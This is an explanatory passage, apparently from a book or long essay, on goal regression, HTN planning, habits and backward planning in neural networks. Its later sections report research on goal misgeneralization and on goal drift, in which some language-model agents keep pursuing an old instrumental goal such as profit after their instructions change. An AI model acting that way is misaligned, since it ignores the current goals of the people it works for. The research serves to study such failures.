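Goal regression can produce exact distances to the goal. A breadth-first search finds every set of conditions one action away from the goal, then every set two actions away, and so on. If it labels each set with that number of actions, the fewest actions needed from any state is the lowest label among the sets the state satisfies.

These labels contain the same information as the learned values in the earlier delivery example. With that example's discount of 0.9, a state with *n* actions left has a value of 0.9 to the power *n* − 1. A regression planner can therefore use the operators and the current goal to compute the values that a learner would acquire over many deliveries.

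Working backwards like this is a form of *dynamic programming*, in which a program solves a problem for one step before the end and uses the answer to solve it for two steps. The standard method for finding the value of a state is *value iteration*. Boutilier and colleagues give its rule as

V<sub>t+1</sub>(s) = R(s) + max<sub>a</sub> [C(a) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> Pr(s′ | a, s) V<sub>t</sub>(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in it, C(a) is the cost of action *a* (a negative number) and γ is the discount factor. The sum averages over the states *s′* that the action might lead to, weighting each by its probability. The program starts with arbitrary values and applies the rule to every state in each round.

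To solve a classical planning problem with value iteration, Boutilier and colleagues give a reward of 1 for entering a goal state and 0 for every other step, with no discount. In a deterministic world, a non-goal state then has a value of 1 if the goal is reachable from it and 0 if it isn't, so the values record only reachability. In the delivery problem, the robot can get the parcel to C from every reachable non-goal state, so all of these states have a value of 1, whether or not the robot has the key.

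The number of rounds shows the distance to the goal. If all values start at 0, the value of the starting state stays at 0 for six rounds and becomes 1 in the seventh, because the shortest plan has seven actions. A planner can stop at that point, but value iteration has by then computed a value for every state in every round, including states irrelevant to the problem. Boutilier and colleagues argue that search suits classical planning better because only the goal states have reward, and other states matter only if they bring the planner closer to one.

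Regression also groups states together. Of the 66 reachable states, twelve have the parcel in C, since the robot could be in any of three rooms and the key could be in any of them or in the robot's grip. A search that worked backwards through complete states would have to start from one of these twelve or follow all of them. Regression starts from the single condition "parcel in C". Boutilier and colleagues therefore describe regression as an abstraction technique.

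*Decision-theoretic regression* extends the same idea to uncertain actions and different amounts of reward. It regresses through each possible outcome of an action, weights the results by their probabilities and groups together states with the same expected value. Suppose the delivery robot's moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave it where it was. The robot is in B, the door is open and it is holding the parcel. If V is the value of this situation, a successful move leads to a value of 1 and a failed one leads back to V, so

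V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × V)

which gives V ≈ 0.89. With reliable moves it would be 0.9. The result applies wherever the key is, because the key makes no difference at this point.

With several rewards, the value of a means can also depend on how much time is left. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, an office robot can deliver mail with certainty or try to deliver coffee, which earns a larger reward but may fail. With three steps left, the robot should fetch the coffee because it would have two chances to deliver it. Fetching the coffee has an expected value of 2.43, compared with 2.0 for picking up the mail. With less time, the mail is the better choice. The value of having the coffee comes entirely from the reward for delivering it and the chances of doing so in the time remaining.

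### When the numbers outlast the goal

A program can also store the distances it gets from regression. *Learning Search-Space Specific Heuristics Using Neural Networks* (Yu, Kuroiwa and Fukunaga, 2023) describes a system called SING, which searches backwards from the goal many times, either by regression or by reversing the operators, and records how many steps each state is from the goal. It then trains a neural network to predict this number from a description of the state. A planner uses the predictions to decide which states to explore next.

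Breadth-first search would give exact distances, but only for states close to the goal. SING follows single paths much further back and uses the length of each path as an estimate. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting networks consistently did better than search without estimates and were competitive with FF's estimates on some problems.

The network takes only the state as input, and its weights incorporate the goal. This works well for sliding-tile puzzles because every puzzle of a given size has the same target arrangement, so a planner can train the network once and reuse it for every puzzle of that size.

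A network like this would have the same weakness as any stored values if the delivery robot's goal changed. Suppose SING trains a network that learns the distances for the goal "parcel in C" perfectly. With the robot in A, the parcel in B and the door locked, the network gives a distance of 6 if the key is on the floor and 5 if the robot is holding it. It would still give those distances if the goal became "parcel in A", although the robot would then need four actions either way.

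A planner using breadth-first regression would have computed the same 6 and 5 for the original goal, but it would have discarded them at the end of the run. The numbers cause trouble when a planner keeps them and uses them for a different goal. GPS's ordering and ABSTRIPS's criticalities are also kept when the goal changes, but they don't measure progress towards any particular goal.

### Do methods need estimates too?

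SHOP2's developers wrote its methods to guide the search, so its success in the 2002 competition does not show that HTN planners in general can do without estimates. Methods that a program has learned, or that someone wrote only to describe the task, may leave the planner more choices.

Hogg, Kuter and Muñoz-Avila, in *Learning Methods to Generate Good Plans*, attached learned values to such methods. Their system builds on HTN-MAKER, the method-learning program described earlier. For each task *t* and method *m*, it stores a value Q(t, m), which it updates after each use:

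Q(t, m) ← Q(t, m) + α [R − Q(t, m)]

When several methods apply to a task, the planner, Q-SHOP, chooses the one with the highest value, Q. It sets α so that Q is the average of all the rewards so far, where each reward, R, is the total for the resulting plan for the task. In the experiments, each action counted as −1, so a higher value meant shorter plans on average.

These values could correct the fault in the learned delivery method, which can send the robot for the key even when the door is open. If the system has also learned the three-action method for an open door, both methods apply when the door is open. The longer method has a value of about −7 and the shorter one about −3, so Q-SHOP chooses the shorter one and the robot doesn't fetch the key.

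Hogg and colleagues trained the system on 600 problems in each of two domains, then refined the values on another 600 by choosing methods at random and recording the results. In the blocks domain, SHOP with the learned methods but no values produced plans 13.6% longer than the shortest possible. With the initial values, plans were still 13.3% longer. With the refined values, Q-SHOP found a shortest plan for all but three of 420 problems. The initial values reflected only how the example plans had used each method, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the random trials. In the satellite domain, refinement didn't help, and the plans were on average 7.6% longer than optimal. The planner had to carry out the tasks in the order given, and that order often ruled out an optimal plan.

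The methods alone were evidently enough to find plans, usually reasonable ones. The values persist between runs, but they measure how well a particular way of carrying out a task works on average. They can become outdated, for instance if somebody starts to care about battery use instead of the number of actions. They also ignore everything about the state except whether it meets the method's preconditions, so when two methods apply, Q-SHOP will choose the one with the better average even in states where the other is better.

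HTN planners can be compared more directly in competitions where they all use the same methods. The International Planning Competition held its first HTN track in 2020. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner was HyperTensioN, a planner with an efficient search procedure and no explicit estimates of distance. But it adds that few planners with such estimates took part, so the result doesn't show that estimates are useless. In 2023, planners based on the PANDA system won every track for methods with totally ordered subtasks. PANDA converts the current state and the remaining tasks into a classical planning problem, then applies estimates like those of FF.

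Meneguzzi and colleagues also tested whether language models could write better estimators for HTN planners. They gave each model a description of the domain, its smallest and largest problems, and an example of an estimator for a different domain. The model wrote a Python program that estimates the number of actions left, given the state and remaining tasks. The researchers ran each candidate program on the domain's smallest problem and kept the one that led to the least search. They then tested the selected programs on 180 problems from seven domains, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

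| Source of the estimates | Problems solved, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to break down each task | 132 |
| Number of necessary facts or tasks still missing | 130 |
| Language models, with the model and search algorithm fixed in advance | 143 |
| Language models, using the best result for each problem | 155 |
| PANDA with FF's estimates | 153 |

The first four rows use the same planner, so the difference between them comes mostly from the estimates. The figure of 143 somewhat favors the language models, because it uses the best of the chosen model's candidate programs on each problem. But the standard estimates in the first two rows also had an advantage, because their scores use the best of three search algorithms on each problem. Achieving the 155 in practice would require knowing in advance which model would do best.

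Nine language models wrote 928 programs, but only 482 of them solved at least one problem. Many of the others failed because of simple mistakes in how they connected to the planner.

One of the successful programs, written by Claude Opus 4.6, estimates the work of stacking crates. It adds nothing for a crate already on its target. For any other crate, it adds four actions for each crate in the way (lift, load, unload and drop) and a few more for moving the crate itself. The program stores knowledge about the work of moving crates, but it calculates a new estimate for each state from the remaining tasks and the current problem's goals, so a crate unrelated to either adds nothing.

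The estimates helped more when the methods left more choices open. The standard estimate, in the first row of the table, assumes that the planner will use the shortest method for each task, whatever the state. For the delivery robot, it would give 4 even with the door locked, counting the three actions of the open-door method and one step for applying the method. In the Barman domain, where the shortest method applies only when a task is already complete, the best language-model programs typically needed about 2% as much search. In the Towers domain, they needed 96% as much. At most one method applies in any state there, so the planner has no methods to choose between.

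## What a planner does when a subgoal has lost its reason

The delivery robot doesn't need the key if the parcel has to go to A, or if the door to C is already open. It may still fetch the key, depending on what it has stored from earlier deliveries. A stored value for having the key could send it to A for a key it doesn't need, and so could a recipe that fails to check for one of these conditions.

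### The parcel under changed conditions

As before, the robot and the parcel start in B, the key is in A, the door between B and C is locked, and the parcel has to go to C. Now change one thing at a time:

- The parcel has to go to A.
- The door to C is open from the start.
- Somebody opens the door to C just as the robot arrives in A to fetch the key.

The table shows how many actions different agents take in each case. The HTN planner uses the three methods from the earlier example. In the version without the check, the method that fetches the key no longer requires the door to be locked, and the planner tries that method first. The macro-operator agent repeats its usual seven actions whatever happens. The last agent always chooses the action that leads to the state with the highest stored value, and it learned those values from deliveries to C that all began with a locked door.

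| Agent | Parcel wanted in A | Door open from the start | Door opened as the robot reaches A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, planning again after every action | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Regression, planning once | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| HTN planner, method checks the door | No plan | 3 | 7 |
| HTN planner, method doesn't check | No plan | 7 | 7 |
| Macro-operator | 7, but the parcel ends up in C | 7 | 7 |
| Stored values | 7, but the parcel ends up in C | 6 | 6 |

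In the first two cases, regression finds the three-action plans worked out earlier. In the third case, a planner that starts afresh in A finds that the robot only has to go back to B, take the parcel, move to C and drop it. A planner that made its plan at the start still follows that plan, so the robot unlocks a door that is already open, which the unlock operator allows.

The HTN planner has no plan for A because its methods cover only deliveries to C. Its author could replace C with a variable for the destination, but the door between B and C would still be locked. Even the method that checks the door would then have the robot fetch the key and unlock the door before carrying the parcel to A. Whether the robot needs the key depends on the destination as well as the door, and the method checks only the door.

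Without the check, the HTN planner takes seven actions when three would do. It assigns no value to the key or to any state in which the robot holds it, so know-how alone can keep a pointless subgoal in a plan. The macro-operator agent makes the same mistake for the same reason. PLANEX, which uses a triangle table to skip steps, would need only three actions if the door were open from the start. In the third case it would need six, because no tail of the stored plan starts in A without the key. The robot would take the key, return to B and only then skip the unlocking.

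The agent with stored values goes wrong because, in its earlier deliveries, the door was open only when the robot already held the key, so its training did not show whether the open door or the key made those states valuable. The figure of six applies only if the agent attributes the value to the key. If it attributed the value to the open door instead, it would leave the key alone.

An agent that had also trained with the door open would not have this problem. Suppose the robot is in A and the parcel is in B. With the door locked, the learned values are 0.59 without the key and 0.66 with it. With the door open, the robot has four actions left either way, so both values are 0.73 and taking the key gains it nothing. A well-trained value misleads the robot only if its inputs leave out something that matters, or if training never separated the relevant cases. The values in the table do not take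 the goal as an input, so the robot takes the parcel to C even when somebody wants it in A.

### Replanning and monitoring

Planning again after every action solves the third case, but an ordinary delivery then takes seven searches instead of one. *Execution monitoring* takes less computation. The program compares the actual state with the expected one and changes the plan only when it has to, but it is difficult to decide when a change is necessary.

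*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) examines three programs that repair HTN plans. One, SHOPFIXER, records which facts each part of the plan depends on. After an unexpected change, it looks for an action or method whose preconditions no longer hold. If it finds none, it leaves the plan unchanged.

If somebody opens the door as the robot reaches A, no remaining precondition fails. "Door locked" is a precondition of the delivery method, but a method's preconditions only have to hold before its first action, and the robot has already completed that action by moving to A. Under SHOPFIXER, the robot would therefore still take the key. If the door opened before the robot set off, SHOPFIXER would detect the failed precondition and switch to the shorter method. IPyHOPPER, the second program, would not, because it checks only the preconditions of actions.

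REWRITE, the third program, makes a new plan after any surprise. However, the new plan has to begin with the actions the robot has already carried out and be valid from the original starting state. Only the locked-door method begins with a move to A, so REWRITE would also send the robot on to take the key.

All three programs deal with plans that can no longer work. Zaidins and colleagues tested them on 70 problems from three domains, with 50 randomly chosen disturbances for each problem. Most disturbances removed something the plan needed, such as a rover's data or a camera's calibration. On the last of the rover problems, SHOPFIXER repaired every plan and IPyHOPPER only 36%. But SHOPFIXER takes time to build its record of dependencies, and IPyHOPPER was generally faster on the easier satellite problems. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), a comparison of ways to revise travel itineraries,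 adds that IPyHOPPER's method doesn't guarantee the fewest changes.

To catch a pointless step, a monitor also has to check whether the step's result already holds. NONLIN's goal structure records that getting the key serves only to unlock the door, and unlocking serves only to open it. Once the door is open, the monitor can remove both steps and get the same five-action delivery as regression, without a new search. But it has to keep checking the intended results of all the remaining steps, and restore the removed steps if somebody locks the door again.

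Not every planner keeps a record of dependencies. According to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), planners that produce totally ordered plans can't support monitoring and replanning. SHOPFIXER overcomes this limitation by building its own record of dependencies for plans produced by SHOP3, a successor to SHOP2.

Constant revision can cause a different problem in a learned system. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) describes a neural network in which one part sets subgoals for another. The network's prediction error was 1.674 when it set a new subgoal at every step, worse than the 1.640 with no subgoals. Keeping each subgoal for three steps reduced the error to 1.544. A regression planner doesn't have this problem, since it derives the same subgoal again until something relevant changes. A network that produces a new subgoal each time may change it even when nothing relevant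 has changed, and may do better with one that is slightly out of date.

### Habits as stored values and as stored sequences

The rats that kept following a path to food they no longer wanted were much like a robot that takes the parcel to C when somebody wants it in A. Psychologists call the test these rats were given *outcome devaluation*. A second test, *contingency degradation*, is closer to the case of the open door because the goal stays the same while the way to it changes. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes a version in which the experimenters omit a stimulus from the sequence that leads to the goal. Overtrained rats and humans carry on as before in this test too.

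There are two main explanations. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has one system that plans and another that uses stored values for actions. As *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* explains, control goes to whichever system is less uncertain, which is generally the planning system at first and the stored-value system after more experience. A robot built like this would at first work out why it needs the key. After many deliveries, it would take the key because taking it had acquired a high value.

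Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine instead explain habits as sequences of actions that have become single units, much like macro-operators, so the individual steps need no values of their own. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* illustrates the stored-value account with someone who takes out a phone while standing in line because doing so has often been enjoyable. On Dezfouli and Balleine's account, taking out the phone could just be the next step after joining a queue.

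An interruption might distinguish these explanations, though outcome devaluation can't. Suppose the robot fails to grip the key in A. If it chooses actions using a value for each state, it will try again, because having the key still has a higher value than not having it. If it replays a fixed sequence, it will go back to B without the key and get stuck at the door.

The sequence account works best when a task has a clear beginning and end. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out that many animal experiments have neither, because the animal can respond whenever it likes. Some later versions of the stored-value account arrange the two systems in a hierarchy or along a continuum instead of having them compete.

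Experiments with people can measure the pull of a habitual sequence more directly. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) gave 60 participants a task that built up habitual sequences and required deliberate choices that matched or conflicted with the habit. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, which describes an earlier experiment of this kind, attributes the interference to the sequence priming the next response. Such priming could occur even if the person placed no value on the response.

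In *Habitual Control of Goal Selection in Humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris proposed that people sometimes choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. They reported behaviour in a sequential decision task that fits this proposal. A robot built this way would decide out of habit to get the key, then plan a route to it. It would cope well if somebody moved the key to another room, but it might still go after the key when the door was open. This is closer to the worry about trained agents than a fixed sequence of actions is, because the agent uses its full planning ability to pursue a subgoal it no longer needs.

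### Keys and chests

The experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent collected useless keys was one of the first demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Barnett had suggested the test in 2019. The agent was a neural network that saw each maze as an image. In the test mazes, at most half of the keys could be useful, and collecting the others delayed the reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it had already collected.

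A stored value for keys could explain this, and so could a rule such as "go to a key if there is one in sight". A fixed sequence of moves can't, since the program generated a new maze each time. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because keys offered more frequent feedback than chests.

Training had done little to make the agent learn anything more precise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same test, compares the true goal with a false one that also rewards keys. In most mazes with three keys and ten chests, an agent does roughly the same thing under either goal, but with ten keys and three chests, the false goal leads to long detours. An agent that trains only on the first kind of maze is like the delivery robot that has never seen an open door without having the key.

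In another of their games, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin in tests, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, so that reaching the end did not always mean reaching the coin, greatly reduced this failure. More variety was needed in a maze game where the reward appeared near the top right corner during training. The agent kept heading for the corner until the area in which the reward could appear was quite large.

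The coin game is also the one in which the agent ran past the wall where its learned values peaked. Those values were wrong. Langosco and colleagues compared them across 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, and that the coin's presence made no noticeable difference. They don't report a similar test for keys and chests, so we don't know whether a value for keys was responsible.

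### Goal drift in language-model agents

More recent experiments explicitly give language models an instrumental goal and test whether they stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The final goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. As a step towards that goal, they instructed the models to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. The models then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, buy low-emission stocks and sell high-emission ones. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one.

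The instrumental phase lasted up to 64 trading quarters, and the test phase lasted ten. One score measured drift through action, defined here as failing to put available money into the right stocks. If a model invested 80% of its budget in the right stocks in an ordinary run but only 60% after the instrumental phase, it scored 0.2. Another score measured drift through inaction, or how far the model kept stocks it should have sold.

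All four models drifted more after longer instrumental phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a drift score above zero for action in 240 runs, and showed only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. Drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones.

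To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the instrumental phase with one long message that repeated a single token (a small unit of text). Almost every drift score was much lower, so the length of the text was not the main cause. In another test, they kept the messages to the model but replaced all of its replies and actions with random strings. The models drifted more when the record contained more of these strings, apparently because they continued producing random strings instead of trading.

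The random strings show that a model can carry on with something useless without ever valuing it, but they don't prove that the original drift had the same cause. Models that drifted more in the original experiment also tended to drift more in this one, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reversed the goals, so the models had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then switch to profits. They also measured the current portfolio instead of adding up past decisions, so a model could recover completely. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most then showed little drift, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet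 4.5 did less well.

The task was harder when the models took over from a weaker one. GPT-4o mini managed the fund for the whole instrumental phase and ten further quarters, then a newer model had ten quarters to correct the drift. After a 16-quarter instrumental phase, only GPT-5.1 and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering consistently brought drift down to zero, and after a 32-quarter phase, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the correct goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

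This looks more like an HTN plan with a missing step than a stored subgoal value. The model carries out the new task but doesn't clear up after the old one, whereas a model that had come to value low-emission stocks for their own sake should have kept buying them. Menon and colleagues still count it as drift, because the instructions explicitly required the models to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held. In a related test, making this requirement explicit was enough to make GPT-5-mini's imperfect performance consistent, so at least some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions.

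Another of their experiments resembles changing the parcel's destination. After a model had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although the version of Claude that reasons first usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profits may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier decisions, or may have failed to detect that the instructions had changed.

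The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues had models order a hospital queue, with 30 steps spent on an instrumental goal before the switch. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, all the newer models except Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered completely. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading.

Other work uses the term "goal drift" for different failures. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tests whether coding agents keep to a constraint when something in their work gives them a reason not to. This is more a conflict between goals than a confusion of means with ends. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is closer to that confusion, since it defines drift as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent that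 checks answers insists on certainty at the expense of the task.

A single drift score can't distinguish between causes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) makes this point about two failures, neither of which requires a stored value. In one, the goal is missing from the text the model is working from. In the other, the goal is there, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns.

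In the trading experiments, the model's weights don't change during a run, so anything it learns there disappears with the record of that run. The experiments can show a model treating a means as an end for a while, but not keeping a value from one run to the next. An experiment by Arghal and colleagues comes closer to testing for something lasting. GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door, and they suggest that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

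Arghal and colleagues also gave the model two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas a model with no preference would presumably have done so in about half. This is evidence of an attraction to keys, but a learned habit of going towards them would produce the same result. Varying the length of a detour to the key could separate the two. A model that had stored a value for the key should pick it up less often as the detour got longer, because it would weigh the key against the delay, whereas a model following a simple rule to fetch any key in sight would go to it at any distance.

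## Backward planning in trained neural networks

An agent's choices can show how much it will give up for a useless key, but they often don't show how it made those choices, so researchers have started to look inside trained networks. Some of these networks build plans, partly by working backwards from the goal. It is much less clear whether they also store values for the intermediate steps.

### What a network can represent

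*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a network must be to carry out goal regression in its layers. It studies goal-conditioned policies, which take the current state and a goal and return the next action. One such network could control every delivery, whether the goal is "parcel in C" or "parcel in A". Because the goal is an input, the weights don't have to favour any particular goal or the steps towards it.

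The theory covers *relational* networks, which apply the same weights to every object or group of objects, so they can handle problems of any size. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are one example. The *depth* of a network is its number of layers, and its *breadth* is the largest number of objects it processes together.

In the simplest construction, each layer does one step of breadth-first regression, until a set of conditions matches the present state. About seven layers would be enough for the seven-action delivery. If no set had more than three conditions, and each condition involved at most two objects (as "parcel in C" does), the network would need a breadth of six. In blocks problems, however, a set can contain any number of conditions, so no fixed breadth is enough for this construction.

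### Regressing one condition at a time

*Serialized goal regression* needs less breadth because it handles an action's preconditions one at a time. The planner achieves the first precondition, then the second while protecting the first, and so on until it can perform the action. To drop the parcel in C, the robot first picks up the parcel and then goes to C while still holding it. The planner rejects the reverse order because the robot can't fetch the parcel if it has to stay in C. That order led GPS to its nine-action plan.

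The planner doesn't always need to protect the conditions it has achieved. The shortest way to C never involves putting the parcel down, so the planner can ignore the parcel while planning the route. The *regression width* of a problem is the largest number of conditions the planner has to protect at once. Mao and colleagues assign a width of 0 to Logistics, a standard problem in which vehicles carry packages between cities, and a width of 1 to clearing a block.

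In their blocks problem, lifting a block and putting it down are separate actions, and the robot can hold one block at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, block A is on block B, and the goal is for B to be clear. The planner uses this rule:

*To make B clear, have A on B, make A clear, free the hand, then lift A.*

A is already on B. To clear A, the planner applies the same rule one block higher. C is clear and the hand is free, so the robot lifts C. It could then free its hand in one action by putting C on the table or back on A, but the planner has to protect "A clear" at this point, so the robot puts C on the table. The robot then lifts A, and B is clear after three actions. A taller tower needs more actions, but the planner still protects only one condition at a time.

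For a problem with N possible facts and width k, Mao and colleagues prove that serialized regression takes time

O(N<sup>k+1</sup>)

apart from the work of listing the possible actions and orders, which is also polynomial. The planner works on one of N conditions while protecting at most k others, so it meets at most about N<sup>k+1</sup> different combinations. With 100 facts, that is 100 combinations at width 0 and 10,000 at width 1. A network that carries out this search still needs a depth proportional to the length of the plan, but its breadth depends only on the width and on how many objects a fact can involve. For clearing a block, a breadth of four is enough, however many blocks there are.

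The bound holds only if the best plans for the separate conditions fit together into a best plan for all of them, which they don't in the Sussman anomaly. The planner could go back and try other ways of achieving the first subgoal, but that takes longer. It could also treat the two subgoals as a single new condition, but the number of extra operators grows exponentially with the number of conditions combined. The widths that Mao and colleagues report are for goals with a single condition.

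### Choosing a rule without search

A network can be much smaller if it can use the state to choose a rule. Mao and colleagues call the part that chooses a *regression rule selector*. It takes the state, the condition to achieve and the conditions to protect, and returns one ordered list of preconditions and one action. Without a selector, the network would have to search over operators, the order of their preconditions and objects. To clear block B, the selector only has to find the block on top of it.

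For the tower of three blocks, the network starts from "B clear" and finds that A is in the way, so "A clear" becomes the subgoal. It then finds that C is on A and is clear, and that the hand is free, so it returns the action of lifting C. After the robot lifts C, the network starts again from "B clear". A is now clear but the hand is full, so the subgoal is "hand free", with "A clear" protected, and the network returns the action of putting C on the table. On the third run, it returns the action of lifting A. The network works out the subgoals again on each run, so it doesn't need to store them between runs.

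Such a network tracks only one subgoal at each level, together with its protected conditions. Its depth depends on how many subgoals are nested inside one another. If every rule leaves two preconditions to achieve, ten levels can produce a plan of about a thousand actions. The advantage is smaller for towers of blocks, because each rule leads only to the next block up, so a taller tower needs more levels. The network can handle taller towers by applying the same layer repeatedly or, if the input already records which blocks are above which, by finding the top block in a single step.

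For the delivery robot, the selector could contain one rule for a locked door and another for an open one, much like the HTN methods that check the door. Because the selector chooses again after every action, the robot would abandon the trip for the key as soon as somebody opened the door. The weights would contain know-how, but no value for having the key. This shows that such a network is possible, but not that training will produce one, since a person has to write the selector or the network has to learn it.

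### Tests of the theory

Mao and colleagues trained small networks on problems with about ten objects and tested them on larger ones. In Assembly3, the network has to select one object from each of three categories in turn, so that the first matches the second and the second matches the third. Only one combination works, so choosing the first object requires looking two matches ahead, which takes two layers. In their version of Logistics, a truck has to find a route between cities on one-way roads, so it can't undo a wrong turn.

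| Task | Depth of network | Success with 10 objects or cities | With 30 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3 | 1 layer | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3 | 2 layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 3 layers | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics | Grows with the number of cities | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ten cities, both Logistics networks had three layers and did equally well. With 50 cities, the growing network had eleven layers, enough to follow the longest routes. However, Mao and colleagues chose the formula for its depth by hand, so the network didn't have to learn how far to look ahead.

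A network can also have a high success rate even when it is too shallow to find short plans. When the task was to clear a block, both a three-layer network and a deeper one always succeeded, since moving clear blocks to the table at random works eventually. But with 50 blocks, the three-layer network took 15.7 actions on average and the deeper one took 3.5.

These 2023 experiments used networks with 64 units per hidden layer, on tasks chosen to test the predictions about depth. Mao and colleagues left general-purpose planners, such as language models, to future work.

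Their analysis gives a less encouraging result for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several boxes may block a target, and no simple rule gives the order in which to move them. Moving one box may also use up the free space that another needs. The planner therefore can't reduce every level to achieving one condition while protecting a fixed number of others, and the construction doesn't produce a network of constant breadth. The theorems only give network sizes that are sufficient, so they don't rule out a smaller network. But Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and Mao and colleagues think it unlikely that any network of fixed size can solve it in general.

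### Learning the preconditions

Mao and colleagues start from hand-written operators. An earlier system, *Regression Planning Networks* (Xu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2019), learned from examples what each subgoal requires. One network predicts a goal's preconditions from the current view of the world. A second predicts which parts of a goal depend on which others, and two more predict whether a subgoal already holds and whether a simple controller can reach it directly. A program starts with the final goal, splits it into parts, chooses the part to do first and, if the controller can't reach that part, replaces it with its predicted preconditions. It repeats this up to ten times.

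One of their tests resembles the delivery problem. An agent had to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a particular square in the room behind it. During training, it had learned to open doors, some of which were locked, and to go through an unlocked door to a square, but it had never had to do both in one task. In another test, the agent learned from tasks with two doors and then had to open four or six. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part.

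| Test | Full system | No backward planning | No splitting of the goal | One network predicts the next subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, locked door, then square | 98.8% | 7.8% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Four doors | 91.9% | 46.0% | 18.2% | 1.2% |
| Six doors | 64.3% | 21.1% | 0% | 0% |

Backward planning let the system join two plans it had learned separately. The door had to be open for the agent to reach the square, and since the door was locked, the agent needed the key. The precondition network uses the current view, so it can leave out the key when the door is unlocked. In 21% of the attempts with six doors, the network mistakenly predicted no precondition even though the controller couldn't reach any of the subgoals.

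The surrounding program made the networks plan backwards, and Xu and colleagues trained them on thousands of demonstrations in which every intermediate goal was labelled. The networks learned what a subgoal requires without learning a value for it, but the experiment can't show whether a network would start planning backwards without being built to do so.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

There is now good evidence that a network can at least start to plan without such help. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on 250 million moves to play Sokoban on 8×8 boards with four boxes. The network is *model-free*, meaning nobody gave it a model of what its actions do or a procedure for searching through them. It is also recurrent, so it runs its layers three times before each move and keeps its activations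 for the next one.

Bush and colleagues looked for plans using *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a feature from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received only that square's activations, so it had little capacity to compute a route itself. Probes given the raw board instead did far worse.

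Together, the predictions form routes that connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues show examples of routes that grow forwards from a box, backwards from a target, or in several places at once. In some examples, the network replaces an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, which is consistent with the network using the extra time to improve its plan.

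A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. If the change worked, the agent would solve the level by the long route.

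| Route to change | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Results for random patterns varied widely, but the probes' patterns clearly did better. In the examples shown, the agent's internal plan changed along with its behaviour.

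Plans of this kind can also respond to changes in the level. In some examples, walls appeared or disappeared during play, and the network adapted its route. Bush and colleagues don't give a success rate for these cases, but in them the network behaved more like a planner that recomputes its subgoals than an agent that repeats a fixed sequence.

### How the network extends a path

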